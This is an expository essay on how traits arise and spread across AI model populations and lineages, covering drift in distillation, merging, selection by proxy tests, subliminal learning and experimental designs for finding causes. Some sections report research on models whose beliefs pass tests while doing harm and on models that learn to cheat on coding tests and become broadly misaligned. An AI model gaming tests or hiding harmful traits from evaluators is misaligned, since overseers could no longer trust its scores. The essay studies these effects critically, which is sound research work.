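When all learners had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting and earned almost nothing. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average, they ended up playing generous tit-for-tat, in which they nearly always returned cooperation and forgave about half of all defections. Each learner then earned almost 0.5 per round, close to the most they could all earn together.

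Both populations first lost nearly all their forgiveness. In the mixed population, the fast learners soon became defectors while some slow learners had hardly changed. By the time the slow learners lost their forgiveness, there was little pressure on their reciprocity, so some of them still reliably returned cooperation. These agents later made cooperation worthwhile for everyone else. Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed that the outcome depended on this stage by changing the learning rates once it began. The mixed population still reached cooperation when given a single low rate, and the uniform population still ended in defection when given varied rates.

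They also proved that one condition on the spread of reciprocity at this stage guarantees defection, and that another guarantees cooperation as long as the agents stay unforgiving. Neither simulated population met either condition when it reached this stage. The uniform population met the condition for defection by step 1,900, but the mixed one started to become forgiving before it met the condition for cooperation. The theorem could therefore be used to confirm the uniform population's outcome once it was under way, but not to predict the mixed population's.

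As with the coin tosses, outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. In groups of 10, many combinations of payoffs and learning rates gave mixed results across repeated runs. In groups of 1,000, nearly every run with the same combination ended the same way. Adding a little random noise to the updates led a population with equal learning rates to cooperate, but it did not help an isolated pair cooperate.

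### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), language models played a game much like the one with two doors. In groups of 24 to 200, randomly paired agents each picked a name from a list, such as letters of the alphabet. They gained points if their names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent received only a short record of its own recent games and no indication that it belonged to a group. With all four models tested, groups arrived at a shared name without central direction.

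Some names won much more often than others, even when agents tested alone, with no record of earlier games, showed no preference between them. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. (It is an original illustration, not the researchers' model.) Suppose every agent picks A or B with equal probability at first and keeps its choice after a match. After a mismatch, 90 percent of those that chose A stay with it, but only 70 percent of those that chose B do. If $x$ is the share choosing A, its expected share in the next round is

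$$x^2+0.9\,x(1-x)+0.3\,x(1-x)=x+0.2\,x(1-x).$$

A therefore spreads as if it had a constant advantage of 0.2, and in a large group it nearly always wins. A developer who checked only each agent's first choice would find no bias.

Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always chose the same alternative name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the group abandoned its convention. The share needed varied from a few percent to more than half, depending on the model and on which name the group had adopted.

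The two-door game helps explain why the numbers can differ so much. If agents make no mistakes, committed left-goers must make up more than 3/7 of the group to overturn a convention of going right, and committed right-goers must make up more than 4/7 to overturn a convention of going left. When agents sometimes make mistakes, a smaller share is enough. At the same 5 percent error rate as before, the average time a right-going group takes to switch falls from 5 million rounds to about 1,200 when four of its twenty agents are committed left-goers.

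The language-model agents adapted in context, by responding to the record of past games in their prompts. Their weights did not change during the experiment, so the results are not direct evidence about what training in groups would produce. Clearing the records would erase the convention, but it would remain if the agents had learned it through training.

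## Traits passed from one generation of models to the next

A convention that exists only in a prompt disappears when the developer clears the prompt. A trait in a model's weights can last much longer, because developers rarely build a new model from scratch. They copy an existing model and fine-tune the copy, or they average the weights of several models, a technique called merging. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher". Traits can also pass between models by accident, when text that one model wrote ends up in the training data of another.

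A copy of a model's weights includes whatever that model learned in training, whereas animals mostly don't inherit what their parents learned. This difference affects how fast a useful behaviour can spread. Lo and Zhao prove that if individuals can't learn, a population may take arbitrarily long to adapt when the best behaviour is rare at the start. If individuals can learn and pass on what they learned, the time to adapt doesn't depend on how rare that behaviour was.

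### Learning from a parent's output

Distillation usually passes on less than a copy of the weights does, because the student is trained on only a sample of what the teacher can do. Gilestro (2026) models this loss in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*. He represents a model as a list of probabilities, one for each item it might produce, where an item can be a fact, a skill or a way of behaving. To make a child, he draws $n$ samples from the parent, counts how often each item comes up and uses those frequencies as the child's probabilities. This is the Wright-Fisher process without selection, with training samples rather than models as the population.

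Gilestro measures diversity by the probability $H$ that two items drawn at random from a model are different. Suppose we draw two items from the child. With probability $1/n$ both come from the same training sample, so they match. Otherwise they go back to two separate draws from the parent, which differ with the parent's probability $H$. On average, each generation therefore multiplies diversity by $1-1/n$, and after $t$ generations

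$$H_t=H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t.$$

With 200 samples, a lineage loses half a percent of its diversity per generation and has about 61 percent left after 100 generations.

Rare traits can disappear much sooner. If a model admits ignorance in one answer out of 200, a sample of 200 answers has a 37 percent chance of containing no such admission. A child model trained on such a sample never admits ignorance, and neither do its descendants unless something brings the habit back. Overall diversity would have fallen by only half a percent, so a developer who tracked the average would hardly notice.

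The objective in this model is to match the parent's output, and it favours no item over another. Every item keeps its original frequency when averaged over many lineages, but each lineage eventually has only one item left. An item that starts at 5 percent has a 5 percent chance of being the one that remains.

Real learners can do better than counting, because they can also find patterns in the order of their samples. In *Structural Drift*, Crutchfield and Whalen (2012) study chains of such learners and show that Kimura's neutral drift is a special case of the process. If an agent strictly alternates between the left and right doors, a student that only counts exits would copy the proportions with some error, and these errors would build up over the generations. A student that recognises the alternation would learn it exactly, and so would its own students. Drift affects whatever looks random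 to the learner, so a rule that a model follows in every output should survive copying better than an occasional habit.

### How much real data a lineage needs

The standard remedy for this loss is to mix real data into each generation's training set. Let $m$ be the number of real samples added to the $n$ inherited ones, and let $H^*$ be the diversity of the real data. There are $(n+m)^2$ ways to draw two samples from the combined set, if the same one can come up twice. In $n(n-1)$ of them, the draws are different inherited samples, which carry different items with probability $H$. In $m(2n+m-1)$ of them, the draws are different samples and at least one is real. These carry different items with probability $H^*$, because the lineage's frequencies match the real ones on average. Once diversity has settled,

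$$(n+m)^2H=n(n-1)H+m(2n+m-1)H^*,$$

which gives Gilestro's result:

$$H=H^*\,\frac{m(2n+m-1)}{n+2nm+m^2}\approx H^*\,\frac{2m}{2m+1}\quad\text{when } m \text{ is much smaller than } n.$$

In this approximation, the diversity kept does not depend on the size of the inherited sample. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the real data's diversity, and ten keep about 95 percent, whether the training set has 200 samples or two million. A training set ten times as large makes drift ten times slower, but the same number of real samples is then a tenth of its former share of the set, and the two effects cancel. Conservation biologists have a similar rule that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from losing most of its genetic variety.

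The formula describes where a lineage ends up, but getting there may take a very long time. With two million samples and no real data, a lineage would still have 99.995 percent of its diversity after 100 generations. Adding ten real samples would make no visible difference over the number of generations a developer is likely to train.

Preserving a particular rare trait takes much more real data. A batch of $m$ real samples contains an item of frequency $p$ with probability $1-e^{-mp}$. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 examples, 10,000 real samples per generation have only a 63 percent chance of including it in each generation. The samples also have to cover the right subject. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics. When he took all his real data from one topic, the lineage kept about half of that topic's rare items, compared with 7 percent when he spread the same amount of data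 over all ten.

### Where trained networks depart from the model

Gilestro also ran the process with neural networks, which don't copy frequencies exactly. Two networks that generated sequences smoothed their training data by giving some probability to items absent from it. They lost diversity more slowly than the model predicts, but they also kept spurious items. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs.

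The image generator learned to draw handwritten digits. Gilestro sorted these into thirty kinds (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses). He trained each new copy only on images from the previous one, and within fifteen generations the copies produced only a single blurred shape. When he replaced about 10 percent of the training images with real ones, the copies kept producing all thirty kinds.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for such a fast collapse. In the exact model, with a training set of $n$ images, thirty kinds take about $2n$ generations on average to shrink to one. A collapse in fifteen generations would therefore require a training set of only seven or eight images, too few to train a usable image generator. The network's inductive bias toward common outputs must have caused most of the collapse.

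This matters for the rule about real data, because a bias doesn't weaken as the training set grows. Suppose (this is an original illustration) that a learner's bias removes a fraction $b$ of a trait's frequency in every generation, and that real data make up a share $g$ of the training set. The trait then settles at

$$\frac{g}{g+b-gb}$$

of its real frequency. If $b$ is 5 percent, ten real samples added to 200 inherited ones keep half of the trait. Ten added to two million keep about 0.01 percent. The number of real samples is therefore what counts when traits disappear through sampling luck, and their share is what counts when they disappear through bias. Gilestro cites an earlier finding that the number predicts collapse better than the share, so sampling luck may be the main problem in some systems. His own experiments with networks varied the share, so they can't separate the two.

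### Merging several parents

A model can also inherit from several parents. If only one of $N$ parents has learned something, averaging their weights shrinks that parent's change to $1/N$ of its size. Gilestro compares this to an objection the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised against Darwin in 1867. Jenkin argued that if children were an average of their parents, a rare improvement would be diluted away within a few generations.

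Merging can still combine skills. In one of Gilestro's experiments, the best of three specialist language models averaged 0.81 across all their tasks, and a merged model reached 0.87. But when he trained specialists to follow opposite conventions, such as sorting a list in ascending or descending order, their merged model did worse than either parent on the disputed questions. Across 39 pairs of specialists, merging tended to do more damage when the parents disagreed on a larger share of questions (rank correlation 0.45). The distance between the parents' weights did not predict the damage.

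Repeated merging was worse. Three lineages each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. Those that never merged reached an accuracy of about 0.80, while those that merged with another lineage every time fell to 0.27. Gilestro tested whether conflicting conventions caused this collapse by changing when the lineages met them, but the collapse came at about the same time as before. Something else that grows over the generations must determine the timing, perhaps the amount of training or the number of skills. His design couldn't separate these two.

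### Selection by an imperfect test

So far every model has had the same chance of becoming a parent. Developers usually choose parents by a test score, which is only a proxy for what they want. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gives each simulated model a set of "beliefs" and each belief two numbers. One is its alignment signal, which is what the test rewards, and the other is its true value, the good or harm it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative. (No intention to deceive is involved.)

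In the simplest version, a model's score is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions bring out. The program picks parents by softmax selection with strength $\beta$, and the children are exact copies of their parents. Eicher varied the correlation $\rho$ between signal and true value and ran each setting 50 times.

When signal and value were uncorrelated, deceptive beliefs made up 34.7 percent of the total at the end. This share fell steadily as the correlation rose and reached zero when signal and value were identical. The average test score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43, while the average true value rose from roughly zero to 0.40. A developer who saw only the scores couldn't have told a population with no deceptive beliefs from one where they made up about a third of the total.

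Selection didn't create all of these deceptive beliefs. For the distribution he used, Eicher gives the expected starting share as

$$\frac{1}{4}-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi},$$

which is 25 percent when $\rho$ is zero. The test therefore raised the share by about ten percentage points. It favoured beliefs with a positive signal, and with no correlation half of those do harm.

In another version, Eicher drew the beliefs from three clusters, which he called benign, neutral and deceptive. When only a tenth came from the deceptive cluster, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32 percent. He finds this troubling, but some of the rise comes from how he counts deceptive beliefs. The neutral cluster lies close to zero on both measures, so some of its beliefs have a positive signal and a negative value and therefore count as deceptive from the start.

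### Drift, or a shortage of variants?

Making selection stronger had little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs in these populations, which stayed between 19.0 and 21.4 percent across all values of $\beta$. Eicher concludes that without mutation, drift is the main cause of change and the starting conditions largely determine the outcome.

His results fit the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Drift has no preferred direction, so over 50 runs it should leave the average score near its starting value of zero and the deceptive share near 25 percent. Instead, the score rose to about 0.4 and the deceptive share at zero correlation ended about 13 standard errors above 25 percent, consistent shifts that only selection could have produced.

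A simpler explanation for the weak effect of $\beta$ is that, without mutation, selection can't take a population beyond its best original member. Stronger selection finds a model near that limit faster, but weak selection ends up with a similar one. Eicher observed this difference in speed, as the populations became uniform almost at once at $\beta=15$.

A later version of the simulation added mutation by sometimes replacing inherited beliefs with random ones from the common pool. At $\beta=15$, the average score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. Random replacements don't raise scores by themselves, so selection must have been strong enough to pick out the useful ones. If drift had been overwhelming selection, chance would have determined which new beliefs survived, and the score would not have risen like this.

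The most direct test would be to change the number of models, since drift weakens as a population grows. Eicher's main text describes no such experiment and gives no population size, so readers can't calculate $Ns$. Ideally, the small and large populations would start with the same set of distinct models, with more copies of each in the larger one. A larger random population would also start with more variants, making it hard to tell whether size or variety caused any difference.

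Mutation made the tests easier to pass but didn't raise the average true value, which fell slightly from −0.058 to −0.083 as $\beta$ rose from 1 to 15. Eicher then tried several remedies. A test that became better at recognising true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered the scores. A test that kept adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs reduced the average true value when used alone. Combining both with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering the scores. Eicher calls this a synergy, but he didn't test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear which of them the result depends on.

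### Hitchhiking

In genetics, hitchhiking is the spread of a trait along with a useful one. The same can happen whenever developers copy whole models. A large population protects against drift but not against hitchhiking.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 maze agents go left and 300 go right, and the doors are equally good. One agent, which could be any of the 1,000, then acquires a new skill that gives it a 10 percent advantage. If its descendants take over, they will all use the door it used, so there is a 30 percent chance that the whole population ends up going right. The takeover would take roughly 140 generations, whereas drift alone would take about 1,200 to make the agents uniform. With a million agents, drift would take more than a million generations, but the skill and the door habit would still spread in fewer than 300.

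The habit spread so quickly that the test might seem to favour right-hand doors, but checking this would require agents that go right without having the skill. The hint-following that Soubki and colleagues studied spread within single training runs for a related reason, because rewarding correct answers also strengthened whatever tended to come with them.

Eicher suggests that hitchhiking occurred in his simulation too. In one version, each question brought out several similar beliefs at once, and he argues that low-signal beliefs could "piggy back" on high-signal ones. With mutation, this change raised the average score from 0.96 to 0.99. But he reports only averages and doesn't track individual beliefs, so the suggestion is plausible but untested.

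### Subliminal learning

Hitchhiking requires the trait to be somewhere in what gets copied. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, and named this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher instructs the teacher to love cats, then asks it to continue lists of numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything but numbers. The student trains on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, it then says "cat" more often than it did before training.

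The effect is most reliable when the teacher and student come from the same original model, and a simple network shows why this might matter. (The example is an original illustration.) Let the network's output be $w\cdot x$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ the weights, and let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by $d$. On an input $x$, the teacher's output differs from the student's by $d\cdot x$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\eta\,(d\cdot x)\,x$, and multiplying this by $d$ gives

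$$\eta\,(d\cdot x)^2\ge 0.$$

So whatever the input is about, the step never moves the student away from the teacher along $d$, and it usually moves the student closer. If the two had started with different weights, the step would also correct for all their other differences, and could move the student either way along $d$. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that teacher and student language models must share the internal structures that connect a preference to small changes in the numbers.

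*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports apparent exceptions, in which traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad enough range of questions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect grows during pre-training, and that copies from later in training are both better teachers and better students.

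Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on a training method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The "rank" of the add-on determines how much it can learn. A love of cats was passed on best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, while a love of dolphins wasn't passed on at any rank. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. Other researchers also find the effect only with small add-ons, but they regard this as a clue to how it works rather than a reason to dismiss it.

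The prompt also affected the result. One student, a Qwen model, was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using prompts that included Qwen's standard opening instruction. When the test included the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers. Without the instruction, it mentioned them in 13 percent, not far above the original model's 9 percent. Chance played a part too, and the random seed used to generate the numbers affected the result much more than the seed used to train the student.

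What the student acquires is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in these studies always like the animal being tested, so the student may be acquiring only a tendency to think of owls, for example, and not a liking for them. The trait can also change during transfer. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student's answers sometimes shifted more towards something related to the teacher's favourite than towards the favourite itself, and a test for the teacher's exact trait would miss this.

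In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model to prefer owls, then had each copy produce 30,000 lists of numbers. They trained the next generation, starting again from the original model, only on the lists that passed a filter, and repeated the process for each later generation. The original model never mentioned owls in its test answers, while the first teachers mentioned them in every answer, their students in 55.6 percent, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent.

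The average over lineages fell by about 10 percent per generation after the first step, which neutral drift doesn't explain, since drift would keep the average level. A steady pull back towards the original model is more likely, because every student started from a fresh copy of it. Three lineages are too few to estimate how much luck contributed. Vo and colleagues also picked two of the three teachers because many of those teachers' lists passed the filter. The filter removed about 98 percent of the output from two of the eight teachers they examined, and a lineage founded on a teacher of this kind failed to pass on the trait. The filter thus acted as selection among lineages, favouring teachers that kept to numbers.

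A trait can also persist after it stops showing in a model's output. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. But their internal activity was still shifted in the direction associated with the original owl-loving teachers. Adding the shift from one of these models to the untrained original model's activity made the original mention owls, even without the instruction. A developer who tests a descendant with only one kind of prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that the lineage has lost a trait.

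The student's training objective in these experiments is to predict numbers, and neither the objective nor the content of the data mentions owls. Selection doesn't explain the trait either, because nobody chose students for liking owls. Predicting the trait would require knowing which model wrote the data, which model the student started from and how the developer trained it.

### Family trees of public models

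The best record of inheritance outside the laboratory comes from Hugging Face, where developers often state which model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected information on 1.86 million models and reconstructed their family trees. They compared the models' descriptions, including licence, language and task, and found that related models were more alike than random pairs.

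The changes from parent to child mostly went in consistent directions. In 15 percent of the 320,065 cases where both licences were known, the child's licence differed from its parent's. Laufer and colleagues found an order for the twenty most common licences, broadly from restrictive to permissive, that 84 percent of these changes followed. Models that supported many languages tended to have children that listed only English. Laufer and colleagues call such trends "drifts", but drift in the sense used here would produce about as many changes one way as the other.

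They also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more alike than either was to the parent. Random changes would have the opposite effect, since siblings differ by two sets of changes and a child differs from its parent by only one. Changes in a consistent direction can make siblings more alike than parent and child, but only if they are common enough. Suppose each child independently switches a feature from A to B with probability $\mu$. It matches its parent with probability $1-\mu$ and its sibling with probability $(1-\mu)^2+\mu^2$, which is higher only if $\mu$ is above one half. Licences changed in 15 percent of cases and tasks in 23 percent, so independent changes to them can't explain the result. Other parts of the description may change in most children, or siblings may change together because one developer uploaded several versions.

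Documentation software may explain some of the resemblance. The documentation of about 30 percent of the derived models included a phrase such as "automatically generated", and children's documentation was typically half as long as their parents'. If a popular program fills in the same fields for everyone, sibling models will look alike on paper however they behave. The traits in this study are what developers wrote about their models, and a model whose page lists only English may still answer well in French.

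Laufer and colleagues suggest that the consistent trends reflect pressure from the market or from developers' habits. The market causes selection if users prefer English models and developers therefore build on them more often. If developers tend to fine-tune on English data, the trait can also spread without selection, because children shift towards English relative to their parents even when English models have no more descendants than others. The Price equation has a separate term for each cause. Comparing parents with their children measures only the change in transmission, so finding selection would also require checking whether models with a given trait leave more descendants.

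## How to test which explanation holds

Public family trees show which models descend from which, but not why a trait spread. A developer who controls the training process can test for the cause by keeping most of the process fixed, changing one part and checking whether the trait changes too. The developer could change the objective, the seed, the population or the checkpoint from which training continues, or even the whole pipeline.

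### Crossing objectives with seeds

To find out whether the objective is responsible for a trait, a developer can train several runs under each of two objectives, with a different seed for every run. The variance of the trait level $T$ across all the runs then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[T\mid\text{objective}]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid\text{objective})\big].$$

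The first term in the sum depends on how far apart the objectives' averages are. The second is the variation among runs with the same objective, which the objective can't explain.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a language model to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. The model writes out its reasoning before it decides. To test how much the decision depends on the content of that reasoning, they cut the reasoning off halfway and counted how many decisions changed, then repeated the test with neutral filler of equal length. The "dependence gap" is the share of decisions that changed with the filler minus the share that changed with the cut. Before reinforcement learning, it was $0.403-0.277=0.126$. They then did three training runs with each of two rewards.

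| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Accuracy plus a "faithfulness" bonus for depending on the reasoning | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

The averages differ by 0.056 in the direction the bonus was meant to produce. With standard deviations of 0.091 and 0.024 within the two groups, the standard error of this difference is

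$$\sqrt{\frac{0.091^2}{3}+\frac{0.024^2}{3}}\approx 0.054.$$

The difference is therefore about as large as its standard error. There are ten ways to divide these six numbers into two groups of three, and five of them give a difference at least this large. The choice of reward accounts for 21 percent of the variation in the sample, but random labels would account for 20 percent on average. So we can't tell from these runs whether the reward affected the trait. The results are consistent with no effect, but also with a true difference of 0.15.

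Each of the six gaps, including the negative one, was statistically significant across the test questions. A developer with one run per reward could have reported anything from an advantage of 0.18 for the faithfulness bonus to a disadvantage of 0.05. Mendi and Bent conclude that comparisons between rewards should count training runs rather than test questions.

All six gaps are also below the original 0.126. Reinforcement learning may have weakened the model's dependence on its reasoning under either reward, and comparing only the two rewards would not show this.

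The same method can attribute variation to different stages of training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pre-trained 278 small transformers on geometric facts about 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on angles that combined cities from both. The final pre-training losses were within 5 percent of one another, but accuracy on this test ranged from 7 to 50 percent.

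When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of these models with fourteen seeds each, the pre-training seed explained 89.9 percent of the variance. They had picked the seven to cover the whole range of results, which exaggerates the differences between models. With 43 randomly picked models and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the figure was 73.6 percent. Such a percentage depends on which runs are compared, so it isn't a fixed property of the training process.

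Sometimes the variance can't be split neatly between starting weights and data order. Yang and Park combined the starting weights of each of ten models with the data orders of all ten. A model's original score predicted neither how its starting weights did with other data orders nor how its data order did with other starting weights. The score seems to depend on the particular combination. But they trained each combination only once, so noise from other sources, such as rounding, could also have contributed.

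### Strengthening selection or enlarging the population

When models in a population copy one another, a developer can change the number of models or how strongly high scorers are favoured, and repeat the whole process several times. The table gives the expected results for a trait that is already fairly common.

| Cause of the trait's spread | Stronger selection | Larger population |
|---|---|---|
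| The test favours the trait | The average rises faster | Repeated populations agree more closely |
| Drift | The average stays the same | Repeated populations diverge more slowly |
| Copying changes models towards the trait | The average changes little | The average still rises, with less scatter |
| Hitchhiking on a useful skill | The trait spreads or disappears faster | It can still spread or disappear quickly |

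Real results may be less clear, since very strong selection also increases drift. A hitchhiking trait can closely follow the strength of selection in one population and disappear in another, depending on which model first acquired the skill, which is why the experiment is repeated.

The equivalent within a single model's training is a dose-response test, in which the developer varies how much the data favour a trait. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions whose majority answer differed between two groups of people, such as Democrats and Republicans. They made eleven training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0 to 100 percent in ten-point steps, and trained three language models on them in five ways.

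The models' opinions shifted with the share of training data that favoured one side. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their data. On other questions, their opinions changed mostly while the share was between 30 and 70 percent, and then levelled off. Comparing only 80 percent with 100 percent might therefore have suggested that the data had no effect on those opinions.

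Liu and colleagues also tested whether the effect of the dose depends on the model's existing preference. They took eleven copies of one model, each with a different preference, and trained each copy further on all eleven mixtures. With supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, every copy became neutral at a mixture between 40 and 60 percent. With direct preference optimisation, where the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a balanced mixture left the copies close to their starting preferences. The same final data can therefore remove an earlier preference or largely preserve it, depending on the training method.

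### Comparing the spread with a neutral model

A neutral model predicts what would happen if a trait made no difference to the score. Suppose a trait starts at a share $x_0$ in several separate populations of $N$ models. Under the Wright-Fisher process without selection or mutation, the variance between the populations after $t$ generations is

$$x_0(1-x_0)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^t\right].$$

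With 40 models per population, a starting share of one half and ten generations, the standard deviation is 0.24. One population could easily end at 30 percent and another at 75 percent through luck alone. But the average of ten populations should stay within about 0.15 of one half, so if it reached 80 percent, drift would be a poor explanation. (Dalla Riva's check on small language models compared observed and expected changes in a similar way.)

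Biased copying can also raise the average, so a rise doesn't show that the test favours the trait. A wide spread is also ambiguous. If noisy scores reduce the effective population size from 40 to 10, the neutral standard deviation grows from 0.24 to 0.40, and a developer who used the actual number of models would mistake drift for another effect.

The simplest neutral model for separate training runs assumes that all the trained agents are equally good and that their scores differ only through luck in the test. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tests this assumption for programs that control a robot arm. Four copies of the model SmolVLA, trained with different seeds on 50 demonstrations, succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times in ten attempts. The variance of these counts is 8.25, while equally good copies would give about 2.5, so the copies probably differ. The main difference was whether the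 arm started moving at all. Copies of another model, ACT, differed no more across seeds than expected by chance.

Researchers can test whether training shifts a trait in a particular direction, as well as how widely the results spread. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports on models that were deliberately given flaws and then trained to answer more consistently. Misalignment fell in 72 percent of 160 runs, while a process with no preferred direction would lower it in about half. If the runs were independent, chance would produce such a result less than once in ten million times. However, the count pools several training methods, and runs that share a method or a starting model may succeed or fail together.

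A developer can also build the neutral case by training a model on random rewards. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this in their August 2026 report on their company's Greek reasoning models, which is also the source of the three repeated runs described earlier. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of answers without the requested final line from 24 to 2.5 percent, while random rewards produced no such improvement. Since random rewards contain no information about the format, the improvement must have come from the real reward, not from extra training. One control run wouldn't be enough for a trait that varies between seeds, because the two-action learner in the section on chance settled on one door even when both doors gave the same reward.

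### Restarting from successive checkpoints

To find out when a trait was settled, a developer can save copies of a model during training and continue each copy several times with new seeds. Let $V_t$ be the average variance of the final trait among continuations of the same copy saved at step $t$, and $V_0$ the variance among runs from the beginning. The share of the outcome already settled by step $t$ is then

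$$R(t)=1-\frac{V_t}{V_0}.$$

For the two-action learner with equal rewards and a learning rate of 0.2, the share of the outcome that is settled after $t$ steps is $R(t)=1-0.99^t$. This share reaches half after 69 steps and 90 percent after about 230, although the learner hasn't yet fully committed to either action.

If $R$ stays low until late in training, late chance events matter. If it rises early, the cause lies in the early steps, and the developer can change the order of the early data to see whether it matters. If the runs agree from the beginning, $V_0$ is zero and the formula doesn't apply. The agreement could come from the objective or from the algorithm's bias, and restarting can't separate the two because every copy has both. A restart should also restore the optimiser's memory of recent updates and the learning-rate schedule, because resetting them would itself disturb training.

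Yang and Park tried a version of this with 266 of their models. They fine-tuned each one from the point where its pre-training loss first reached a fixed value. The results had a correlation of 0.84 with those from fine-tuning the fully pre-trained models, so the ranking was mostly settled by that point. But some models reached that loss after 230,000 steps and others only at the end of pre-training, after 656,000. For the slowest models, both measurements started from practically the same weights, which must have raised the correlation somewhat.

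They also tested which property of a good model helped. They trained two poor models further while making their internal activity more like a good model's, and accuracy on the combined angles rose from under 10 percent to 28 and 27 percent. When they instead trained the poor models to imitate the good model's output, accuracy was only about 7 percent. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation because it changes the suspected cause directly. It also suggests that tests of a model's output before fine-tuning could have missed the difference between the good and poor models.

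Small effects are easier to detect when the training runs being compared use the same random numbers. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes 114 checkpoints, each continued three times with a brief change to the penalty on large weights and three times without the change. Each run with the change used the same random numbers as one run without it, so the two differed only in the intervention. The responses were repeatable enough to measure for individual checkpoints, at least over a short period of further training.

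Replaying one training run can show that an outcome is possible, but not how common it is. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports a failed run of a network that grows a picture of a flower. The final version died out, but a replay revealed a temporarily usable checkpoint at step 1,053 of 8,000. According to the paper, one replay doesn't show how often this happens or why later training ruined the result.

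### Predicting new pipelines in advance

An explanation made up after the fact can fit almost any result, so a harder test is to write down what a new training pipeline will produce before running it. Brown and Young did something similar with latent policy gradients, which they fitted to maze agents trained in one stage and tested on agents trained in two.

Learning to cheat on coding tests can cause emergent misalignment, much as training on insecure code does. An instruction during training that presents the cheating as acceptable can prevent this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether giving a model the same belief beforehand would also prevent it, and found that it did not. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then expressed the belief when asked, defended it in debates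 and judged its own cheating more leniently.

After reinforcement learning, the model was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, although anyone relying on those tests would have predicted that it could learn to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other five. There are 126 ways to choose four of the nine runs, so the probability that these four would have the highest scores by luck is 1 in 126, or 0.008. In a control experiment, documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views did produce models with those views. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but are less effective at replacing an old one. The next step would be to predict which other beliefs can be taught as new associations and which would require replacing old ones.

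Kirouane and Petrocheilos also recorded some predictions before training. They expected carefully selected examples of reasoning to beat randomly chosen ones by more than two percentage points, but the scores were 69.5 and 69.0. They correctly predicted that reinforcement learning would repair the answer format. Reinforcement learning also increased the model's compliance with requests to think in English by 9.1 points, which was less than they had predicted.

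A correct forecast is stronger evidence for an explanation if a simple rule would have got it wrong. If every earlier model flattered its users, predicting that the next one will do so requires no theory of training. The new pipelines should include some for which the competing explanations predict different traits, such as one with the same reward but a different network. The test also needs several pipelines, because someone who guessed the direction of a trait by tossing a coin would get at least eight out of ten right about 5 percent of the time.

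### Models that share data or ancestors

Models from three companies may share a trait for reasons other than the training objective, so the shared trait shouldn't count as three separate confirmations that the objective produces it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping internet text, similar training on human feedback and similar network designs as causes.

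*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on a public leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, roughly twice the baseline. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Among models from different companies, the most accurate may therefore make the least independent errors.

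If $n$ models have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, they give as much information about the average as

$$n_e=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Suppose a trait were as strongly correlated between laboratories as those forecasting errors, with $\rho=0.78$. Five laboratories would count as about 1.2, and even a hundred would count as fewer than 1.3.

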